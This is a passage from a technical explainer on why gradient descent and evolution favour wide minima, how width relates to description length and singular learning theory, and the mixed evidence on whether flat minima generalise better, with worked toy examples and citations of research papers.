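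With label noise, the limiting path steadily lowers the trace, which is the sum of the curvatures. Noise of equal strength in every direction makes the parameters wander randomly along the valley, with a drift that lowers the sum of the logarithms of the nonzero curvatures. These two measures of width can rank the same solutions differently. For example, label noise favours a solution with curvatures 4 and 4 over one with curvatures 1 and 9, because the sum is 8 rather than 10. The drift from equal-strength noise favours the solution with curvatures 1 and 9, because the product is 9 rather than 16 and the sum of logarithms is therefore lower.

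Training with plain minibatch noise may not lower any fixed quantity. For general noise, Damian and colleagues proved only a local result, and they constructed an example in which minibatch SGD cycles forever. So it has been proved that some kinds of noise reduce curvature, but not that SGD always does.

The drift can still matter a great deal where it exists. Li and colleagues studied a linear predictor with d inputs, of which only κ affect the answer. Each weight is a difference of two squares, so the curvature varies between solutions. Label noise lets SGD find the relevant inputs with a number of examples proportional to κ ln d, whereas gradient descent from a very large starting point needs a number proportional to d. For ten relevant inputs among a million, κ ln d is about 138, although the proof does not specify the constant factor.

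### The effect of finite steps

Gradient descent without noise also has a small bias when its steps are stable. The path of steepest descent normally bends, but each step is straight, so the parameters leave the path slightly. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, calculated which continuous path the steps do follow. To a first approximation, it is the path of steepest descent for a modified loss:

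L + (η/4)|∇L|²

The added term penalises steep slopes. Over one step, the gap between gradient descent and the modified path is provably of order η³, while the gap between gradient descent and the original path is of order η². *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) stresses that a gradient step has to be compared with the continuous path, because comparing it with a straight line of the same length would show no difference.

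In the product model, |∇L|² is r²(a² + b²), so at equal error the penalty is larger where the valley is narrower. This steers the run towards flatter solutions as the loss falls. But the penalty is zero everywhere on the valley floor, so it cannot move a run that has already reached it. It also cannot help a run escape from a local minimum, as Barrett and Dherin note.

The effect can be very small. Gradient descent started at (2.2, 0.6) with η = 0.1 ends at a curvature of 4.90, compared with 4.91 for infinitely small steps. Barrett and Dherin found larger effects in networks, where bigger step sizes led to flatter regions and better accuracy on new data. A bigger step size also changes other things, so they added the penalty to the loss directly, which improved an image classifier's accuracy on new images.

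That experiment shows that the penalty can help, but not that it explains most of what ordinary training does. Cohen, Damian and colleagues found that the modified path matched gradient descent only slightly better than the original continuous path while training was stable, and that it failed at the edge of stability. Most of the difference between gradient descent and the continuous path arose there, so bouncing seems to matter more than this correction in the full-batch runs they studied.

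*On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Dherin and colleagues, 2021) extends the calculation to SGD that uses every example once per pass through the data. Averaged over all possible minibatch orders, SGD descends the original loss plus a penalty on the squared slope of each minibatch's loss. This penalty favours places where the overall slope is gentle and the minibatches have similar slopes.

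The result requires the step size multiplied by the number of minibatches per pass to be small, an assumption the researchers call "an extreme approximation". With 50,000 examples, batches of 100 and a step size of 0.1, there are 500 minibatches per pass and the product is 50. The effect may still be real, but the formula cannot reliably predict its size in such a run.

### Other optimisers

Most large networks are trained with variants of gradient descent, and these have different stability limits. Momentum, for example, adds part of the previous step to each new one. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues showed that the standard form raises the limit from 2/η to (2 + 2β)/η, where β is the share carried over. With η = 0.5 and β = 0.9, the limit rises from 4 to 7.6, so a minimum such as (2.5, 0.4), with a curvature of 6.4, becomes stable. But in the analysis by Damian and colleagues, the same β makes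 the label-noise penalty ten times as strong, so momentum can also speed up the drift away from sharp minima.

Adam, a widely used optimiser, combines momentum with a separate step size for each parameter, based on the recent size of its slope. RMSProp does the same without momentum. Separate step sizes change which valleys are too narrow. If a has step size p and b has step size q, a perfect solution of the product model is stable when

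pb² + qa² < 2

At (4, 0.25), p = 0.5 and q = 0.05 give about 0.83, so the solution is stable, although gradient descent with η = 0.5 for both parameters would leave it. Raw sharpness is therefore a poor guide to which solutions an adaptive optimiser can reach.

Adaptive optimisers can still move towards flatter regions. Cohen, Damian and colleagues found that RMSProp's oscillations lower the curvature, which lets it take larger steps. The formula for the finite-step penalty does not apply directly to adaptive optimisers, and *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) works out the corresponding corrections for Adam and RMSProp.

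Optimisers can also reach different solutions for reasons unrelated to stability or noise. Without its averaging over past steps, Adam moves every parameter by the same amount, however steep its slope. With tiny steps from (2.2, 0.6), this keeps a − b constant and leads to a curvature of 4.56, compared with 4.91 for gradient descent. From (3, 0.1), Adam reaches the higher curvature, 10.4 compared with 9.2. Muon, a newer optimiser that evens out each weight matrix's update across directions, would make the same moves as Adam here if it also ran without averaging, because the two rules can differ only on matrices with more than one entry, and each matrix here has one.

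### How closely evolution matches gradient descent

Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, proved that an evolutionary algorithm matches SGD in a particular limit. The algorithm makes random changes, or mutations, to copies of the current parameters, scores each copy separately, and keeps the best. As the number of copies goes to infinity and the permitted change goes to zero, the best copy approaches the result of an SGD step on the same minibatch.

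A smooth landscape looks like a tilted plane up close, so the best point within a small distance lies in the direction of steepest slope, and an unlimited random search will find it. The proof requires a nonzero slope and excludes algorithms that combine several copies, such as evolution strategies and genetic algorithms with recombination.

Realistic searches are far from this limit. In 100 dimensions, the chance that a random direction lies within 30 degrees of the slope is around one in 10³¹. Kucharavy and colleagues acknowledge that such a close match is unrealistic in more than 100 dimensions, but argue that it is unnecessary because many different directions improve a large network. Their algorithm trained a network with 9,854 parameters to recognise handwritten digits with over 60% accuracy in 800 steps, using only 20 copies per step. This shows that random search can train a large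 network, but not that it follows the same path as SGD.

The comparison also simplifies the biology heavily. It assumes that mutations are so rare that each one spreads through the population or disappears before the next arrives, and it ignores how sex mixes genes. Natural selection also acts on the connections in an animal's brain only indirectly, through genes that influence how the brain grows and learns, whereas gradient descent changes a network's connections directly.

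The main problem with applying the proof to width is that it matches the two processes under conditions that remove most of the known reasons they favour wide solutions. As the step size η approaches zero, the stability limit 2/η goes to infinity and the finite-step penalty disappears. When mutations are very rare, a population gains no extra robustness, as the previous section showed. Outside those conditions, the two processes favour wide solutions for different reasons. Mutations still harm the offspring of a perfectly adapted organism, whereas minibatch noise vanishes once a network fits every example.

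## Why wide minima can mean shorter descriptions

A solution in a wide minimum can be described in fewer bits, because parameters that can vary a lot without hurting performance don't need to be specified precisely. It is less clear when a solution that is short in this sense is also simple in the ordinary sense.

### A network as a message

In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, Hinton and van Camp (1993) imagined a sender who has the training inputs and the correct answers, and a receiver who has only the inputs. The two agree on an architecture in advance. The sender trains the network, then sends its weights and a correction for each wrong output, so the receiver can reconstruct every answer. According to the minimum description length principle, the best model is the one that makes the whole message shortest. More complicated weights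 shorten the message only if they save more bits in corrections than they take to send.

Suppose a weight must lie between −8 and 8, and every value in some interval of length 1 works equally well. The interval fills a sixteenth of the range, so four yes-or-no answers, or 4 bits, are enough to locate it. If only an interval of length 1/64 works, locating it takes 10 bits. In general, locating a region that fills a fraction 2^(−k) of parameter space takes k bits.

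The sender still has to transmit an exact value, which seems to waste digits. Hinton and van Camp let the sender choose the value using random bits, which could themselves be another message. After reconstructing the answers, the receiver can rerun the training, find the tolerated stretch and recover the random bits. At a precision of 1/1,024, for example, the weight takes 14 bits to send and the receiver recovers 10, so the weight still adds a net 4 bits to the message.

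*Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) used a more direct code. The sender repeatedly halves the range of a weight, writes down which half contains the weight, and stops when the remaining interval fits inside the tolerated stretch. The tolerances of all the weights form a box around the solution, and the message gets longer as the box's volume shrinks.

They also built a training method that penalises small boxes. In one test, a network with 20 hidden units had to decide from noisy data whether a point's horizontal coordinate was above zero. The method left only one hidden unit active and disconnected the irrelevant vertical coordinate, while ordinary training kept changing the weights to fit the outliers. The test shows that a preference for wide regions can simplify a network. But this method imposed the preference explicitly, and ordinary gradient descent has only the weaker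 tendencies described in the previous section.

### How fast the volume shrinks

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, replaces the box with the true shape of the low-loss region. Let V(ε) be the volume of all settings near a minimum whose loss is at most ε above it. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (ln 1/ε)^(m − 1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. The multiplicity m, a whole number, adds a slowly changing correction. The description grows by about λ bits each time the permitted loss halves. If the loss curves upward in all d directions, λ is d/2.

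Two loss surfaces, with weights w₁ and w₂ each ranging from −1 to 1, illustrate the effect of degeneracy. The first, w₁² + w₂², is a round bowl. The second, w₁²w₂², is zero whenever either weight is zero, so its lowest points form a cross.

| Permitted loss ε | Bowl: share of square | Bowl: bits | Cross: share of square | Cross: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 7.0 | 33% | 1.6 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 13.6 | 5.6% | 4.2 |
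| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 20.3 | 0.79% | 7.0 |

The bowl's share is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. The cross fills a share of √ε × (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)), so λ is ½, with a logarithmic factor that makes the region larger still. Taking λ as half the number of curved directions in the Hessian would wrongly give 0 for the cross, because every second derivative is zero at its centre. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives such crossings as a case where the learning coefficient, rather than the Hessian's rank, measures the freedom to change parameters.

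The cross is also the loss of the product model a·b·x when the correct answer for the input 1 is 0. If the correct answer is 1, the lowest points form the curve ab = 1, which does not cross itself. In the square from −2 to 2, the settings with ab within 0.01 of 0 fill about five times the area of those with ab within 0.01 of 1. Even in this tiny architecture, the simpler function "always answer 0" therefore has a code about 2.3 bits shorter than "copy the input".

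Curvature matters less than λ when the permitted loss ε is small. A hundredfold increase in curvature in one direction adds 3.3 bits to the description at any value of ε, whereas a larger λ adds more bits each time ε is halved. Changing the units of the parameters also leaves λ the same, and *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) calls it a "reparametrisation-invariant measure". In the product model, (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have very different curvatures, but λ is ½ at both.

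The formula describes the limit of very small ε, which a real training run may never reach. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of the loss c²w² + w⁴ with a small c. With c = 0.1, the coefficient is close to ¼ when the loss is well above 0.0001 and close to ½ when it is well below that. They call the choice of scale an open problem.

### The trade between fit and volume

The coefficient has a precise role in Bayesian learning, which starts with a spread of possible settings and gives more weight to those that predict the data well. After n examples, the learner favours the region with the lowest value of

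n × loss + λ × ln n

The second term is the description length needed to locate the region. With n examples, a learner can distinguish losses that differ by about 1/n, so the relevant volume is V(1/n), and this length grows as λ ln n.

Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 2, and solution B has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 5. With 1,000 examples, A scores about 124 and B about 135, so the learner prefers A although it fits worse. With 10,000 examples, A scores 1,118 and B 1,046, so the learner prefers B. The preference switches at about 2,300 examples. If the losses are equal, the learner always prefers the solution with the lower λ once there are enough examples. *Patterning* (2026) describes this principle as internal model selection.

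Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) proved in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that the same quantity measures the length of a message. They constructed a code that sends a model and then the data, and showed that it is longer than the ideal code by λ log n, minus a much smaller term that depends on m. The code adds up the volume of all settings that make nearly the same predictions, so the settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) share one description, although one is much sharper than the other.

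The proof assumes that the examples are independent and that the model can represent the true pattern exactly. The preference for a low λ has been proved for Bayesian learning, but Urdshals and colleagues note that similar trade-offs in SGD have so far only been observed empirically. A function can therefore have a short description because it occupies a large volume of parameter space, yet gradient descent may not find it.

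### What makes directions flat

Hebbar (2022), in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, proposed that throwing away information makes a network's minimum wider. A network with N parameters has to satisfy one condition for each of its k training examples, which normally leaves N − k directions in which the fit stays perfect. If two conditions coincide, there is one more such direction. This is likely when an early layer erases the difference between two inputs, because all later layers then treat them identically.

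For example, suppose the model is c × ReLU(ax) + d, and the correct answer is 5 for both inputs, −1 and −2. With a = 1, the ReLU unit outputs 0 for both inputs, so d = 5 fits them whatever c is. Small changes to a and c don't affect the fit, so there are two flat directions. With a = −1, the unit outputs 1 and 2. A perfect fit then requires both c = 0 and d = 5, so only a can change without affecting the fit.

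A more general account counts features. Let g be the list of slopes of the network's output with respect to each parameter, for one example. At a perfect fit with mean squared error,

Hessian = 2 × average over examples of ggᵀ

In a model w₁u + w₂v, the entries of g are u and v, the features that the weights multiply. If both features are always +1 or −1 and they are uncorrelated, the two curvatures are 2 and 2. If they are identical, the curvatures are 4 and 0, because raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the output unchanged. If they are uncorrelated but u is ten times as large, the curvature along w₁ is 200. Width thus depends on how many independent features the network has and how large they are.

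Bushnaq and colleagues use this form of the Hessian to trace flat directions to the network's structure. Flat directions arise when either a layer's activations or the gradients flowing back to it are linearly dependent, or when several ReLU units are active on exactly the same examples. The researchers also argue, less formally, that separate modules add degeneracy.

### Doubts about counting flat directions

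A feature's size can depend on how the model is parameterized. Doubling a feature and halving its weight leaves the function unchanged but quadruples the curvature with respect to that weight. The number of independent features is safer to interpret, but it still describes only the training examples.

In the ReLU example, the wider solution with a = 1 predicts 2c + 5 for the new input 2, which could be any number because c is free. The narrower solution with c = 0 predicts 5 for every input. The wider solution's valley is wide partly because it contains many different functions, so its volume measures the description length needed to match the training answers, not the length needed to specify any one function. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how far a network's outputs move from their original values instead of how much its loss rises. This separates functions only if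 their outputs differ on the inputs chosen for the measurement, and in this example they don't differ on the training inputs.

A commenter on Hebbar's post did not expect the calculation to reveal much about deep learning, because it uses standard facts about smooth functions and almost nothing specific to neural networks. The commenter also suspected that "information loss" might only be another name for dependent gradients. In Hebbar's own experiments, on networks with about 20 parameters and four training examples, neither the number of flat directions nor the complexity of the circuit was a good predictor of which solution training would find.

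*Why I stopped being into basin broadness* argues that the Hessian is the wrong object to study. Its informative part comes from the slopes g, and researchers can examine those directly to see how training on one example changes the output on another. In a linear model, such as the toy model with two weights, the slopes are the inputs, so every solution is equally wide.

A reply to that post defends a version of the original idea. It accepts that second derivatives are inadequate but argues that the learning coefficient, λ, solves this problem because it can still distinguish between valleys whose curvature is zero. However, the reply concedes that practical training is not Bayesian, so the theory's bias toward low λ does not automatically carry over.

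### Flatness that every function shares

Many flat directions come from the architecture, and we learn little about the function from them. In a linear network with two layers, multiplying the first weight matrix by any invertible matrix and the second by its inverse leaves every output unchanged. The simplest case is multiplying a by 10 and dividing b by 10 in the product model. ReLU units break most of these symmetries, but only weakly.

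Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, measured how much of the flatness this explains. They trained a ReLU network with 410,880 parameters to classify small photographs, then made a linear copy with the same weights. Changing the copy's weights along any of 383,232 directions, 93% of the total, does not change its output for any input. Another 26,748 directions affect the copy only through kinds of variation that are weak in the data. These two groups contain nearly all of the ReLU network's almost flat directions.

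Kühn and Rosenow could compute only the 5,000 directions with the largest curvature. These covered about 95% of the 900 directions in which the linear copy is sharp, so the remaining 400,000 or so directions must lie almost entirely within the flat groups. The network reached only 53% accuracy, but the same symmetries exist in any architecture that contains such layers.

The figure of 383,232 depends on the sizes of the layers, not on what the network learned. Flatness of this kind shortens the description of every function by roughly the same amount, so it cannot explain why training would lead to one function rather than another. Similarly, a layer of 128 different hidden units has 128! equivalent orderings, which saves about 716 bits for any function that uses them. Flatness matters for compression when it varies between functions, as with the extra branch of the valley that appears when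 the product model has to output zero. The small curvature that ReLU units add could also vary, so width can still be meaningful. But the symmetries make a raw count of flat directions a poor measure of simplicity.

### Volumes and compression in real networks

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, tried to measure the volume around a trained network directly. Starting at its parameters, they measured how far they could move in a random direction before its predictions changed by a set amount, and repeated this for many directions. In n dimensions, volume depends on the nth power of these distances, so with 31 million parameters, distances that are 1% longer imply a volume about 10^134,000 times as large.

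A few unusually long directions can therefore contain nearly all the volume, and a plain random sample will almost certainly miss them. Scherlis and Belrose reduced this problem by favouring flatter directions when sampling, which they identified from the gradient sizes that the Adam optimiser records during training. Their method rarely overestimates the volume by much, but they do not know how far its estimates fall below the true value.

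For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, the estimated chance that random initial weights would produce nearly the same predictions is about one in 10^360,000,000. A code based on this probability would take 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per parameter. Simply listing the weights at ordinary computer precision would take only 32 bits per parameter, so the figure is a poor estimate of the model's shortest description. The estimate may understate the volume of weight space that gives these predictions, or the weights may have moved so far from their usual starting values that a code based on those values is inefficient.

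Comparisons between networks are more informative. The estimated volume of Pythia 31M shrank during training, which fits the idea that a model needs a longer description as it learns more. Scherlis and Belrose also trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters, one of which was also trained to do badly on a separate set of images. Both reached a low training loss, but the network with the extra objective ended with a smaller volume. Its volume was larger for much of training, though, because the extra objective also slowed its learning. Volumes are therefore hard to compare unless the networks fit the training data about equally well.

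Urdshals and colleagues tested the link to compression on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer distinct values until the loss had risen by 0.5. Models with a higher estimated λ needed finer rounding, as the theory predicts. The relationship was nearly linear over large stretches of training, with an R² of 0.98, although the fits left out some checkpoints.

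This evidence is weaker than it looks, because λ and the required precision both rise during training, and any other quantity that rises steadily might also fit well. Results for other kinds of compression were less regular. Breaking weight matrices into smaller factors mostly became harder as λ rose, but in the largest model the trend levelled off late in training. The most direct test of width was to add noise of the same absolute size to every weight, and tolerance to this noise had no simple relationship with λ. The researchers suspect that changes in the size of the weights during training interfered.

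The absolute values of λ are also doubtful. The estimates were in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, which Urdshals and colleagues consider unrealistic. Scherlis and Belrose found that the volume around Pythia 31M scaled as if λ were half the number of parameters, or about 15 million. They measured changes in predictions rather than in loss, and gave less weight to parameter settings far from the usual starting values, which could remove much of the degeneracy. But with a gap that large, nobody can yet say how many bits a wide minimum saves in describing a language model.

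### Why evolution often produces simple forms

A genotype is also a message that biological development turns into a phenotype. An RNA sequence of twelve letters carries 24 bits. Based on counts by Aguirre and colleagues, specifying the most common folded shape takes 6.3 bits and specifying the rarest takes 18.2.

Simple forms often need few instructions because they reuse them. Suppose a random genotype has a one in a thousand chance of producing two protein surfaces that stick together. A ring made of four copies of one protein needs only one matching pair of surfaces, which every copy has, so one genotype in a thousand produces it. A cluster of four different proteins needs at least three separate matches, so about one genotype in a billion produces it. Symmetrical clusters can therefore be common even if symmetry has no advantage.

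Dingle, Camargo and Louis turned this reasoning into a general limit in 2018. For many maps from inputs to outputs, the probability that a random input produces the output x satisfies

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) − b)

where K(x) is an estimate of the output's complexity, and a and b depend on the map. The limit follows from a coding argument. Anyone who knows the map can give frequent outputs short codes, so that an output with probability P takes about log₂(1/P) bits. If the map itself has a short description, a frequent output must have one too. The converse does not hold, because a simple output can still be rare.

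Johnston and colleagues (2022) found the predicted pattern in RNA structures and protein complexes, where simpler and more symmetrical forms were far more common. Simpler forms tended to tolerate mutations better, which links short descriptions to width in the evolutionary sense. Selection may also favour symmetry in proteins, so we can't tell from the frequency of symmetrical complexes in nature alone how much the genotype-phenotype map contributes. The RNA calculations are easier to interpret because they count sequences without any selection.

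### Short in parameters and short as a program

Neural networks seem to have a similar bias. Scherlis and Belrose cite evidence that networks with random weights compute very simple functions. For a single threshold unit, we can calculate the probability of each function exactly. Suppose the unit switches on when b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero, where each input is +1 or −1, and b and both weights are drawn at random between −1 and 1. "Always on" and "copy the first input" each have a probability of 1/12, while "on only if both inputs are +1" has a probability of 1/16. "On if exactly one input is +1" has a probability of zero, because no choice of b and weights computes it.

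That last rule can be stated in a few words and computed by a very short program, but it has no description at all in this architecture. The code that Urdshals and colleagues construct is likewise short only for functions that are simple "according to the model's own implicit bias". If a designer built a telephone directory into a fixed layer of a network, a single weight could switch it on, and describing the whole directory would take very few bits.

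Computer scientists usually measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. The choice of programming language changes that length by at most a fixed amount, because a program in one language can run any program written in another. This bound does not apply to networks of fixed size. For instance, a short program can repeat one step a million times, but a network with ten layers cannot run that loop in a single pass. Width can therefore favour short programs only where the architecture, or the developmental process in an organism, already gives those programs a large volume. Hebbar wrote that he did not know how information loss relates to Kolmogorov complexity.

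## Whether wide minima generalise better

The best theoretical reason to expect wide minima to generalise better is that they take fewer bits to describe, and a short description can be used to derive an upper limit on the error on new data. In experiments, networks trained on the same data often generalise better when their minima are wider, but some of the most effective ways of improving a network also make its minimum sharper.

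### What the PAC-Bayes bound guarantees

The PAC-Bayes bound ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") applies to a cloud of parameter settings instead of a single one. Before seeing any data, a researcher chooses a prior P, which is a random spread of settings. After training, the researcher chooses a cloud Q around the solution. With n training examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

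error of Q on new data ≤ error of Q on training data + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n]

Each error is the share of wrong answers, averaged over settings drawn from Q. The term KL(Q‖P) is the number of bits needed to narrow the prior P down to the cloud Q, multiplied by 0.69. It is about 2.8 for the weight in the previous section that took 4 bits to locate. The term is smaller in a wide minimum because the cloud can spread out without increasing the training error.

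Suppose there are 50,000 examples, the cloud gets 3% of them wrong, and δ is 0.05. If KL(Q‖P) is 5,000, the bound limits the error on new data to about 25%. If it is 500, the limit is about 10%. If it is above roughly 100,000, the limit exceeds 100%, so the bound is uninformative.

The bound depends on where a minimum lies as well as how wide it is. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017) trains networks with an objective of this type, and notes that it favours both large regions and regions near the starting weights. A wide minimum far from the prior can therefore have a worse bound than a narrower one close to it.

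The guarantee applies to networks drawn at random from the cloud, and the single network at its centre could do worse. It also assumes that the new data come from the same source as the training data, so it may not hold if the environment changes. Finally, the limit is only an upper bound on the error. A network with a high limit can still have a low error, so the bound does not rule out sharp minima that generalise perfectly.

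### Batch sizes, rescaling and correlations

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber wrote about flat minima in the 1990s, but the idea became much more prominent in 2017, when Nitish Keskar and colleagues compared training with small and large batches. Both fitted the training data well, but large batches led to sharper minima and worse results on new data. Batch size also affects other things, such as the noise in each step, so the experiment could not show that sharpness caused the worse results.

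In the same year, Laurent Dinh and colleagues objected that rescaling can change sharpness without changing the function, as with (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) in the product model. Similarly, multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. Raw sharpness therefore cannot determine how well a function generalises. It could still be a useful predictor if training rarely reaches solutions with such unbalanced weights.

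Large studies disagree on whether sharpness predicts generalisation. In 2020 Yiding Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks, a type used for images, and tested over 40 possible predictors of performance on new data. Measures based on sharpness were among the best. But in 2023 Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues found no reliable relationship in more modern networks. Sharpness mainly correlated with training choices such as the step size, and those choices helped generalisation in some settings and hurt it in others. In several cases the sharper networks did better on data from a different source than the training data.

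Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, is designed to produce flatness directly. Each step moves a short distance ρ uphill, calculates the slope there, and uses that slope to update the original weights. The aim is to lower the worst loss within a distance ρ of the weights. In the product model with ρ = 0.1, this worst loss is about 0.01 around (1, 1) and 0.08 around (4, 0.25), so SAM should favour (1, 1). SAM often improves image classifiers, but the improved networks are not always flatter, so these improvements are not strong evidence for the value of flatness.

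Much of the newer work uses a measure called relative flatness, which multiplies curvature by the size of the weights to cancel the effect of rescaling. A higher value means a sharper minimum, despite the name. In the product model, the curvature along a is b², and multiplying it by a² gives 1 at every perfect solution.

### Better networks at sharper minima

Networks trained on more data can generalise better even though their minima are narrower. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained networks on different fractions of MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, and compared them all on the loss landscape of a small fraction. They estimated basin volumes with a simpler version of Scherlis and Belrose's random-direction method, using 500 directions and a loss limit of 0.1. In the landscape of just 60 digits, the network trained on those 60 had a larger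 basin than the one trained on all 60,000, but it classified about 67.5% of new digits correctly, compared with 97.7% for the other.

A much better solution therefore exists in the small data set's landscape, but training on 60 digits does not find it. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the better solution's small volume. With more data, the large, poor basins shrink or disappear, and a solution that was relatively sharp becomes the widest one left. In their main MNIST network, the greatest distance they could move from the trained solution scaled as the number of examples to the power −0.18. A thousand times more data would reduce that distance to just under 30% of its original value.

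Adding wrongly labelled examples also produced smaller basins, but these networks generalised badly, so sharpness does not explain why the better solution is good. On a fixed data set, both SAM and smaller batches led to larger basins and better accuracy. Keskar's observation therefore holds when comparing networks trained on the same data, but it does not explain why more data help.

Common training methods can have a similar effect to adding data. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, trained the image classifier ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They ran each method from the same ten sets of starting weights. One method, augmentation, trains the network on randomly rotated and cropped versions of the images.

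| Training method | Accuracy on new images | Relative flatness (higher is sharper) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.0% | 35 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 75 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 4,971 |

The plain networks were the flattest, but they were also the least accurate and did worst on blurred or otherwise damaged images. Even SAM on its own made the networks sharper by this measure, which contradicts the usual explanation of why it works. SAM only tests nearby points in one direction at each step, so it can lower the loss there without lowering every measure of curvature.

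Part of the contrast may come from overconfidence, which can make a network look flatter. With two classes, the curvature of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. This product is 0.09 when p is 90% but only about 0.001 when p is 99.9%. The plain networks fitted practically every training image, whereas those trained with augmentation and SAM fitted about 98%. The plain networks' confidence on new images was also off by 19 percentage points on average, compared with about 1 point for the best method.

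Mason-Williams and colleagues also ran a simpler test in which every network generalised perfectly. The task was to separate points on an inner circle from points on an outer one. When they moved the circles closer together, the solutions became sharper, because the boundary between the classes had to fit into a narrower gap. Randomly changing the labels, which forced the networks to fit irregular boundaries around individual points, made the solutions much sharper still. Sharpness seems to reflect how tightly the boundary is constrained, but sharpness alone is not enough to determine whether the constraint comes from the task or from memorised noise.

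### When flatness may be necessary

Dinh's objection shows that a good solution can be made sharp, but not that every bad solution can be made as flat as the best ones. In the product model, multiplying the input by k requires ab = k, so a² + b² is at least 2|k| whatever the values of a and b. Similarly, rescaling a network with many units cannot reduce its sharpness below a minimum, which grows with the strength of the units.

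*Flatness and Generalization* (Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar, 2026) uses this fact to prove a link between flatness and generalisation for two-layer networks. In its setting, the correct answers depend on only a few directions in a high-dimensional input (a multi-index model). If the network's units point in unrelated directions, they need large output weights to reproduce the training answers. For ReLU units and n examples, such a solution is at least about √n times as sharp as the theoretical minimum, even after the most favourable rescaling. With 10,000 examples, that is a factor of about 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

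Their second theorem shows that the flattest perfect solutions do generalise, and that their error shrinks as the amount of data grows. It requires a network that can represent the true pattern almost exactly, and very little noise in the answers. With 10,000 examples and 20,000 units, the permitted noise is on the order of 0.00007 when the signal is of order 1. Real data usually contain more noise than that. The theorem also covers only solutions within a constant factor of the minimum sharpness, and it does not show that training reaches them.

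The flattest solution can fail to generalise in other settings. Vardhan and colleagues discuss an earlier counterexample, a two-layer network learning exclusive-or from inputs that are all +1 or −1. Their own tests mostly agreed with the theory, but the flattest ReLU solution did not generalise on a task with a single relevant direction.

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim, based on larger networks, in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*. They studied grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later begins to answer new ones correctly. In small transformers (the type of network behind language models) learning arithmetic with remainders, the relative flatness measure, which is lower for flatter minima, stayed high during memorisation and fell sharply when generalisation began.

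To test whether the link between flatness and generalisation was a coincidence, Han and colleagues changed the loss to reward sharpness. An image classifier trained this way on CIFAR-10 stayed near 60% accuracy on new images, compared with about 78% without the reward. When they removed the reward partway through training, accuracy recovered. The gap was smaller on a set of photographs in 100 classes, where accuracy was 38% with the reward and 43% without it. They conclude that flatness is "potentially necessary" for generalisation, though they note that encouraging extra flatness does little to improve it.

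But the reward changes more than flatness. A classifier turns a score for each class into probabilities. Raising every score by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, so scores of 2 and 0 give the same probabilities as 7 and 5. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, points out that Han and colleagues used an approximation to relative flatness that can grow without limit under such changes, although the exact measure stays the same. In 45 paired tests, two versions of the same classifier made different predictions after a single training step with the reward.

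Opazo repeated the longer experiment and again saw a large drop, of about 11 percentage points, followed by a recovery once the reward was removed. So the effect is real, but its cause is still unknown. Showing that a solution needs to be flat would require an intervention that changes the flatness and little else.

Grokking looks different under another measure. When Fan and colleagues trained a simple network on arithmetic with remainders, the volume of its basin shrank steadily while its accuracy on new sums rose. The two experiments used different networks, and one measured curvature in the last layer while the other measured distances through the whole parameter space. Whether flat solutions generalise is therefore more than one question, and a single experiment cannot settle it. Fan and colleagues suggest that the final solution is a simple algorithm even though its weights require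 precision. If so, a solution can be compressible without lying in a wide minimum.

### Networks drawn at random

Researchers can test the volume hypothesis without measuring sharpness. They draw random weights until a network fits the training data, then compare that network with one trained by gradient descent. If both do equally well on new data, the architecture is enough to explain generalisation, and the optimiser adds little.

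Some early results supported this view. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) estimated how often SGD reaches each function that fits the training data, and compared this with the function's probability under random sampling. The two were closely correlated, and the paper concludes that SGD is not the primary source of the bias. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) found that the networks filling the most volume were very accurate on a small task with points arranged in spirals. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang et al., 2023) reported that randomly drawn networks matched SGD on small image data sets.

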